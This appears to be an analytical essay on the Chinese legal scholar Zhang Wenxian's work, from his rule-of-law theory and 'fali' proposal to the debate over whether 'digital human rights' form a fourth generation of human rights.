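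The Central Committee met again that October and adopted the goal of a "socialist rule-of-law system". Zhang (2014), in *建设中国特色社会主义法治体系* ("Building a socialist rule-of-law system with Chinese characteristics"), defined the new term as the orderly connection of all the stages through which law operates: legislation, administration, adjudication, compliance, supervision and the training of lawyers. A country can have a complete set of statutes and still lack such a system if enforcement is erratic. He used the concept both to describe how well these stages fit together and to require that they serve the values of the rule of law. He also thought that such a large reform could not proceed by "feeling for stones to cross the river", the reform era's phrase for trial and error.

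By 2017 he was writing directly about Xi Jinping's thought. In *新思想引领法治新征程* ("New thought leads a new journey for the rule of law"), Zhang (2017) took eight points from Xi's report to that year's Party congress and explained what each meant for law. He aimed to explain the points and treated them as settled premises. The year before, he had published a legal analysis of the South China Sea arbitration, a case that the Philippines brought against China and that the Chinese government refused to recognise.

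### *Fali* as the central theme

Zhang made his most ambitious academic proposal of these years in a 2017 article in the *Tsinghua University Law Journal*, arguing that *fali* (法理), the principles and reasons that underlie law, should be the central theme of jurisprudence and a common concern of all legal scholarship. Jilin's English list of his publications translates both *fali* and the name of the discipline (法理学) as "jurisprudence", which obscures his point.

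A rule that lets a court cancel a contract signed under threat illustrates the difference. A specialist in contract law asks what counts as a threat and how soon the victim must apply to the court. The *fali* of the rule is the reason for it, for instance that a promise binds people because they chose to make it. The same reason bears on forced confessions and consent to medical treatment, so scholars in criminal, civil and medical law could discuss it together, with legal theorists supplying the general account. Zhang had a similar aim at Jilin when he proposed a course on philosophical problems in particular branches of law.

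The proposal changes the place of rights in his theory. In 1991 he had made rights and duties the concepts that give all others their meaning. *Fali* is broader, because the reason for a rule may be a right, but it may also be public order, efficiency or a moral tradition. Jurists who put rights first can accept *fali* as the theme and argue that the best reasons are always about rights, while those who put duties or the state first can accept it too. This makes *fali* easier to adopt across the profession than the rights-based theory, but it also means that *fali* resolves fewer disagreements.

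### The 2023 Opinions on legal education

In February 2023 the general offices of the Central Committee and the State Council issued joint Opinions on legal education and legal theory. *两办《意见》大家谈* ("Views on the two offices' Opinions"; Northwest University of Political Science and Law, 2023) describes a long-standing problem in how the authorities managed law schools. The Opinions place overall planning under the Party's central commission for law-based governance, whose office provides general guidance for legal education. They set 2025 as the target date for an improved system.

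*A Programmatic Document for Strengthening Legal Education and Legal Theory Research* (Zhang, 2024) calls the Opinions a milestone in legal education since 1949. Zhang lists their principles, starting with Party leadership and the guidance of Xi's legal thought, then service to economic development and the training of lawyers in both morals and law. He also welcomes their clear allocation of authority. His assessment is wholly favourable, and he had a stake in the policy as a leader of the bodies that would carry it out.

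The Opinions' call for more law teachers to work temporarily in legal institutions combines the practical and political aims. The Supreme People's Court (2026), in *挂职期满：坦诚交流 院校互鉴* ("End of secondment: frank exchange and mutual learning between court and universities"), reports that 63 scholars in seven groups have been seconded since 2012, so the practice began a decade before the policy. Members of the latest group said they had drafted judicial interpretations and seen the pressure of caseloads at first hand. The court's president, Zhang Jun, asked them to use real cases in their teaching and to explain to students the superiority of China's judicial system.

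### Rights in the later work

Zhang's later writing supports a case for continuity. In *Building a Higher-Level Rule-of-Law China*, a January 2025 article in Beijing Daily, he sets six standards for a country strong in the rule of law. The fourth requires the constitution and laws to take human rights as their "fundamental basis" and to limit public power. He writes that good laws must respect human rights and not demand the impossible, and that every political party must act within the constitution. These statements are close to what he taught in the 1990s, though they address power more explicitly than his early pairing of rights with duties did.

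Zhang's priorities have changed, however. In his earlier theory, duties existed for the sake of rights, which belonged chiefly to individuals. In the 2025 article, protecting rights is one feature of a legal order whose ultimate goal is a powerful modern state. In support, Zhang cites the influence of the Tang dynasty's code on East Asia and Han Fei, a philosopher of the third century BC who taught that a state is strong when those who uphold its law are strong. His 1991 article criticised imperial law. He still criticises ancient China for treating law as an instrument, but he now also draws on that tradition to link law with national strength.

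The two positions are compatible as long as a stronger state protects its citizens better. They conflict when officials regard a citizen's claim as a threat to stability. Under the rights-based theory, officials would have to justify restricting that claim. In his later writings, Zhang requires them to act according to law but leaves the Party in charge of making it.

Samuli Seppänen's *Ideological Conflict and the Rule of Law in Contemporary China* (2016) offers another way to read such work. He argues that many Chinese statements about the rule of law are better understood as attempts to produce an effect than as descriptions or strict analysis, and that even paradoxical statements can serve an ideological project. His bibliography lists six works by Zhang and an online encyclopaedia entry about him. The entry suggests that Seppänen introduces Zhang in the text, but the bibliography doesn't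 show what he concludes about him.

Seppänen's approach suits one passage of the 2025 article particularly well. Zhang concedes that the Central Committee has never used the term "rule-of-law power" (法治强国), meaning a country made strong by law, but maintains that the idea is already "systematic and mature" in Xi's thought. The term had appeared in the title of a 2018 China Daily interview with Zhang. Crediting the idea to Xi lets Zhang promote it without appearing to innovate, and then use it as a standard by which China is "still far from the goal".

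## The turn to digital and intelligent-society law, from 2019

In 2019 the journal 人权 ("Human Rights") published Zhang's *新时代的人权法理* ("The *fali* of human rights in the new era"), in which he proposed the term digital human rights (数字人权). It refers to human rights that arise as people conduct their lives through data and networks, or that need new protection there. On 2 September he presented the idea in the newspaper Beijing Daily, under a title that translates roughly as "No digital, no human rights".

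Taken literally, the slogan is false, because human rights existed before computers. It makes more sense as a claim about places where people need a phone to pay, see a doctor or deal with officials. In those places, a patient without a phone still has a right to medical care but may be unable to get that care.

Zhang made the larger claim that digital human rights are the core right leading a "fourth generation" of human rights. Liu Zhiqiang (2021), of Guangzhou University, quotes this claim in *论“数字人权”不构成第四代人权* ("'Digital human rights' are not a fourth generation of human rights"), the fullest reply to the idea. The numbering follows the French jurist Karel Vasak, whose three generations were civil and political rights, economic and social rights, and collective rights, such as a people's right to development.

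Zhang later said he took up the new subject because big data, AI and related inventions were straining the existing legal order. The subject also suited the political agenda. Xi Jinping's report to the 2017 Party congress, on which Zhang had already written a commentary, named a "smart society" among the country's goals. In 2019 China issued eight principles for governing AI, including respect for privacy, as Zhong (2023) notes in *Human Rights Protection in the Digital Age*.

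Other scholars had written on the subject before Zhang. A literature review from Southeast University's human rights institute, *人权研究热点专题(三)* ("Current topics in human rights research, 3"), traces Chinese work on human rights online back to 2008. Most of the early authors denied that these were a new type of right. In *智能互联网时代的法律变革* ("Legal change in the age of the intelligent internet", 2018), Ma Changshan, a professor at East China University of Political Science and Law, described a more fundamental change. He argued that people now act in physical and virtual space at once, alongside machines and under the influence of algorithms, so existing statutes fail to cover much of what they do and courts struggle to settle the resulting disputes. Ma expected the relation between rights and duties to change, and he proposed regulating through computer code as well as statutes. Zhang's contribution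 was to treat this as a question of human rights and to give it a name.

### From land to algorithms

Zhang placed the idea in a longer history in *构建智能社会的法律秩序*, published in 2020 in the journal 东方法学 ("Oriental Law"). An English article of the same name, *Constructing Legal Order in an Intelligent Society*, opened a special issue of *Frontiers of Law in China* in 2022. He uses "intelligent society" (智能社会) to mean a society organised around algorithms, data and AI.

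According to the English abstract, legal order began in agricultural society, where it centred on land. It then passed through an industrial society centred on the market and an information society centred on the network, and it is now becoming an order centred on the algorithm.

Copyright is an example of the last step. Early internet law generally let a video platform wait for a complaint before removing a clip. In the same special issue, Zhang Jiyu describes how law and practice have since moved towards checking uploads in advance, with software that detects infringement automatically. If the software blocks a lawful parody, the user has to contest a decision that no official or judge made.

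Zhang writes that the intelligent society has a "governance deficit", a gap between what needs governing and what existing law can do. Xi had used the same phrase in 2017 about international affairs. To close the gap, Zhang wants a new legal order that is scientific, people-centred, just, inclusive and jointly governed. Joint governance echoes "co-construction, co-governance and sharing", the Party's formula for involving companies, associations and citizens in governing.

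These features can conflict. Software that detects benefit fraud more accurately than officials do may also reject honest claimants whose records are incomplete, making the system more scientific but less inclusive. A legislator would need to know which feature should take priority. Digital human rights, which appear among the article's keywords, could settle some of these conflicts if they set a minimum level of protection that could not be overridden for the sake of efficiency. This would naturally extend Zhang's older view that rights come before duties.

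The four stages are too neat as history and work better as an argument for reform. The Code of Hammurabi regulated merchants and loans in an agricultural society more than 3,700 years ago, and every industrial society still needs land law. In China the network stage was very short, since the public gained access to the internet only in the mid-1990s and Zhang was already describing the next stage by 2020. The last stage is a forecast, and the abstract moves directly from it to calling the construction of the new order "an urgent task". A reader could accept the forecast and still want a different policy, such as keeping algorithms out of criminal sentencing.

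Zhang's 1990 account of legal history, which ran from duties to rights, had a similar form, but its last stage was itself a moral improvement because citizens gained rights. An order centred on algorithms could serve citizens or control them. Zhang therefore has to introduce his values separately, through the five features, without support from the history.

The abstract treats AI risk as a legal problem. It says that AI, big data, cloud computing, the internet and blockchain pose "critical challenges to the current legal order" and also create momentum for a better one.

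Another contributor to the special issue, Qi Yanping, is more alarmed, and reaches a conclusion at odds with the theory that made Zhang well known. Qi thinks the main threat to freedom now comes from private power rather than the state, and wants to recover the "obligations standard" to correct the "rights standard", the journal's English term for putting rights first. One practical argument for this is that people cannot object to profiles that a company has secretly built of them, whereas a duty not to build such profiles works without a complaint. Ding Xiaodong, writing in the same issue, also notes that individuals find it hard to exercise rights over their data. Zhang could reply, as he did to earlier critics, that such duties exist for the sake of the rights they protect. But he would then be conceding that the legislator should start by drafting duties.

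### What Zhang claimed and what Ma claimed

Liu attacks digital human rights as a single doctrine, but in his footnotes he credits Zhang with the term and the claim about a fourth generation of human rights. Almost everything else he criticises comes from an article that Ma published in *China Legal Science* later in 2019.

In that article Ma wrote that the natural person had become an "information person", who lives in real and virtual space in the form of data. He called for recognition of a "digital personality" and listed the rights that follow, including the rights to control one's data, keep it private, share fairly in its use and own it. The state and platform companies would owe the matching duties.

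Zhang's claim does not depend on Ma's concept of the "information person". Someone can think a patient needs internet access to exercise the right to medical care without believing that the patient is partly made of data. Objections to Ma's concept therefore count against Zhang only if he adopted it too.

### The dispute over a fourth generation

In his first objection, Liu assumes for the sake of argument that digital human rights are human rights, and asks whether they form a new generation. He derives a test from the three earlier generations. First-generation rights protect the individual mainly by requiring the state not to interfere. The second generation added duties for the state to provide things such as welfare, and some duties for companies. With the third, peoples and states became holders of rights, which they claim from the international community. Liu concludes that a new generation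 must simultaneously change who holds the rights, who owes the duties, and the basic relation between them.

Digital human rights fail this test. Individuals hold them, states and companies bear the duties, and those duties sometimes require restraint and sometimes action. Liu finds the same structure in the second generation of human rights. He reads the standard examples as old rights under new threats. A database that marks people as suspects before trial endangers the presumption of innocence, and a biased hiring algorithm endangers the right to work. He accepts that rights over personal data are new, but thinks they fit the existing structure.

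But the test is too strict, because Vasak's second generation also fails it. By Liu's own account, individuals held the rights in both the first and second generations, and only the duties and the relation changed. If those two changes were enough then, supporters of a fourth generation can argue that they are enough now. Ma's case rests partly on such a change, the extension of duties from the state to other parts of society. *数字人权的权利证成与实现路径* (2024) ("The justification of digital human rights and the path to realising them"), a later defence, argues that digital life has changed people's attributes, the form of their rights, the system of duties and the structure of power. It proposes new rights to access the internet, to go offline and to be forgotten.

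Liu can still answer that the second generation of rights had already placed duties on companies. Whether a platform's power over its users differs in kind from an employer's power over its workers is a matter of judgement that counting generations will not settle. *数字时代的"数字人权"之辩* (2024) ("The debate on 'digital human rights' in the digital age") rejects the counting altogether. According to the paper, Vasak's scheme is misleading because it separates rights that already work together. Liberties make technical change possible, political rights let citizens correct its effects, and social rights protect those it harms.

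### Data and human nature

Liu's second objection is that the "information person" undermines the moral basis of human rights. In his view, people have these rights because they are human, so a new human right needs some foundation in human nature. He draws three consequences. A digital self that learned and developed on its own might acquire rights that conflicted with those of the living person. If measurable traits such as reasoning or language make someone human, an AI system that had them would qualify for human rights too. And if people can create a digital humanity, human nature becomes something they may choose and manufacture, which is the main ethical objection to editing human genes.

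Liu himself grounds human rights in Kant's account of people as rational moral agents, and adds from Marx that human nature develops in society. Those on the other side of the debate have used the point from Marx. Zhang Shuangshuang, of East China University of Political Science and Law, argues in *Entanglement, Not Mirror* that "digital humanity" is an extension of people's social attributes. If being human includes living among others, and people now do much of that online, then digital life is part of human nature as Marx understood it.

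Ma also took a more defensible position in his 2023 article *数字公民的身份确认及权利保障* ("Confirming the identity and protecting the rights of digital citizens"), where he describes the "digital citizen" as the natural citizen's digital embodiment and expression. Such an expression has no interests of its own, so the conflict that worried Liu need not arise. Ma worries here that platforms and algorithms marginalize citizens, for instance by making decisions about them in their absence.

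*A Further Study of the Deconstruction and Inquiry of "Digital Human Rights"* rejects even the extended account, arguing that a human right must follow from people's original attributes and that "digital humanity" is not one of them. This standard is demanding, because even the right to a fair trial depends on courts, which are no more an original attribute of human beings than networks are. Critics of digital human rights could reply that the right to a fair trial rests on something older, such as the wrong of punishing an innocent person. Supporters can claim a similar basis for digital rights, since being judged in secret by a machine may wrong a person in much the same way.

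### The constitution and the Civil Code

Liu's third objection is that supporters of digital rights cannot show that China's constitution, which does not list these rights, protects them implicitly. Article 33 commits the state to respecting and protecting human rights, but he considers it too vague to create new rights on its own. He reads it together with Article 38, which protects personal dignity, and derives two conditions for an unlisted right. The right must express human dignity, which he understands chiefly as a person's power to decide for themselves, and it must be indispensable to survival and development.

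On dignity, Liu approves only one item from Ma's list, the right to control one's own data. He regards the rest as matters of private law, which the Civil Code of 2020 already covers. The Code protects personal information, and people can consult, copy, correct and delete their own information and sue over a breach.

To assess necessity, Liu cites a 2019 Central Committee decision that gave priority to employment, education, social security and health, and he thinks data rights are less urgent than these. He counts the right to control one's data among the rights that fail this test, although he had just said that it could stand as a basic right. His example of education is also weak. He argues that whether someone receives an education depends on admissions, fees and teachers, none of which is essentially digital. But Chinese schools had taught online for much of the spring of 2020, when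 a child without a device could easily miss lessons.

His argument from the Civil Code is stronger. If a statute already gives people a remedy, calling the same claim a human right may add little. Constitutional status would not add much in court either, because Chinese judges cannot strike down a statute that violates the constitution. It would mainly set a standard for legislators and officials. In August 2021, after Liu's article appeared, the national legislature passed the Personal Information Protection Law, which is based on the constitution, according to its first article. The law binds state bodies as well as companies, so supporters of a new human right got part of what they wanted through ordinary legislation.

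Scholars in this debate faced easier political conditions than rights theorists had in 1989, and could evidently contradict Zhang with official support. Ma's 2018 article was part of a state-funded project on the 2017 Party congress, and Liu's critique came out of a project for the state-backed China Society for Human Rights Studies.

### Digital human rights without a new generation

Wu Dezhi (2024), of Wuhan University, accepts the concept of digital human rights but not the claim that they form a fourth generation of human rights. In *数字人权再反思* ("Rethinking digital human rights") he starts from functional differentiation, the sociological theory that modern society consists of separate systems, such as the economy, politics and law, each with its own logic. Wu argues that digital technology has strengthened this structure, which industrial society created, without replacing it. If so, there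 is no new type of society to produce a new generation of rights. The argument also counts against Zhang's four stages, which treat industrial, information and intelligent society as successive forms.

For Wu, digital human rights stop one system from using technology to invade another, or to invade a person's body and mind. For example, an employer who buys data on applicants' health brings economic logic into medicine. Wu separates a general right of internet access, which keeps people included in every system, from particular rights that protect individuals and their social roles.

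Gao Yifei takes another middle position in *數字時代的人權何以重要* ("Why human rights matter in the digital age"). He treats digital human rights as a standard for judging technology, with personal autonomy at its centre, rather than as a new category of rights or an addition to an old one.

The classification may make little difference in the case of the patient without a phone. Liu can call the problem a threat to the existing right to health, Wu an exclusion from the network, and Zhang a breach of digital human rights, but all three could support requiring the hospital to keep a telephone line and a staffed desk. They would disagree more over a claim that no older right covers, such as a right to go offline.

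The concept is now also used outside academic journals. Zhang Kaibo (2026), in *Protecting digital human rights for the digitally disadvantaged*, reports that Wu used the term at a human rights event in Hubei, where he urged equal access to digital resources for vulnerable groups.

### The Universal Declaration and the courts

Zhang turned towards international debate. In December 2023 he spoke in Beijing at a seminar for the 75th anniversary of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Zhong reports that Zhang praised Xi's global initiatives on development, security and civilisation, saying that they rested on common human values and would help make international human rights governance fairer. Another speaker, Han Xiutao of the Beijing Institute of Technology, raised the risks of generative AI, such as leaks of private data and false information. In 2024 Zhang published an article on the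 declaration.

The declaration assigns most of its rights to individuals, whereas the three initiatives are programmes for states. Zhang's praise for the initiatives is still compatible with his position in the early 1990s, when he left collective human rights to international law.

Some scholars want judges to apply digital human rights directly. *数字人权原则司法适用的逻辑展开* (2024) ("The logic of applying digital human rights principles in court") proposes that a judge first establish that a case belongs to the digital field, then decide whether a gap in the rules calls for a principle, and finally justify giving the human rights principle priority. The proposed principles are control over one's data, fairness in algorithms and a preference for the weaker side against a platform. Judges could use them to decide a case, support their reasoning or test a result. This would give Zhang's idea practical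 force but also give judges wide discretion, since nearly every commercial dispute now has a digital side.

The Supreme People's Court was more cautious in its September 2026 opinion on AI, which relies on existing law. China had no general AI statute to apply. *中国人工智能立法* ("AI legislation in China"), a June 2026 essay in the Hong Kong journal 二十一世紀 ("Twenty-First Century"), describes the government as still studying the subject and intending to draft a law. The court's method resembles Liu's use of the Civil Code more than Zhang's call for a new legal order, but courts have to apply the law in force whatever their judges think of either theory.
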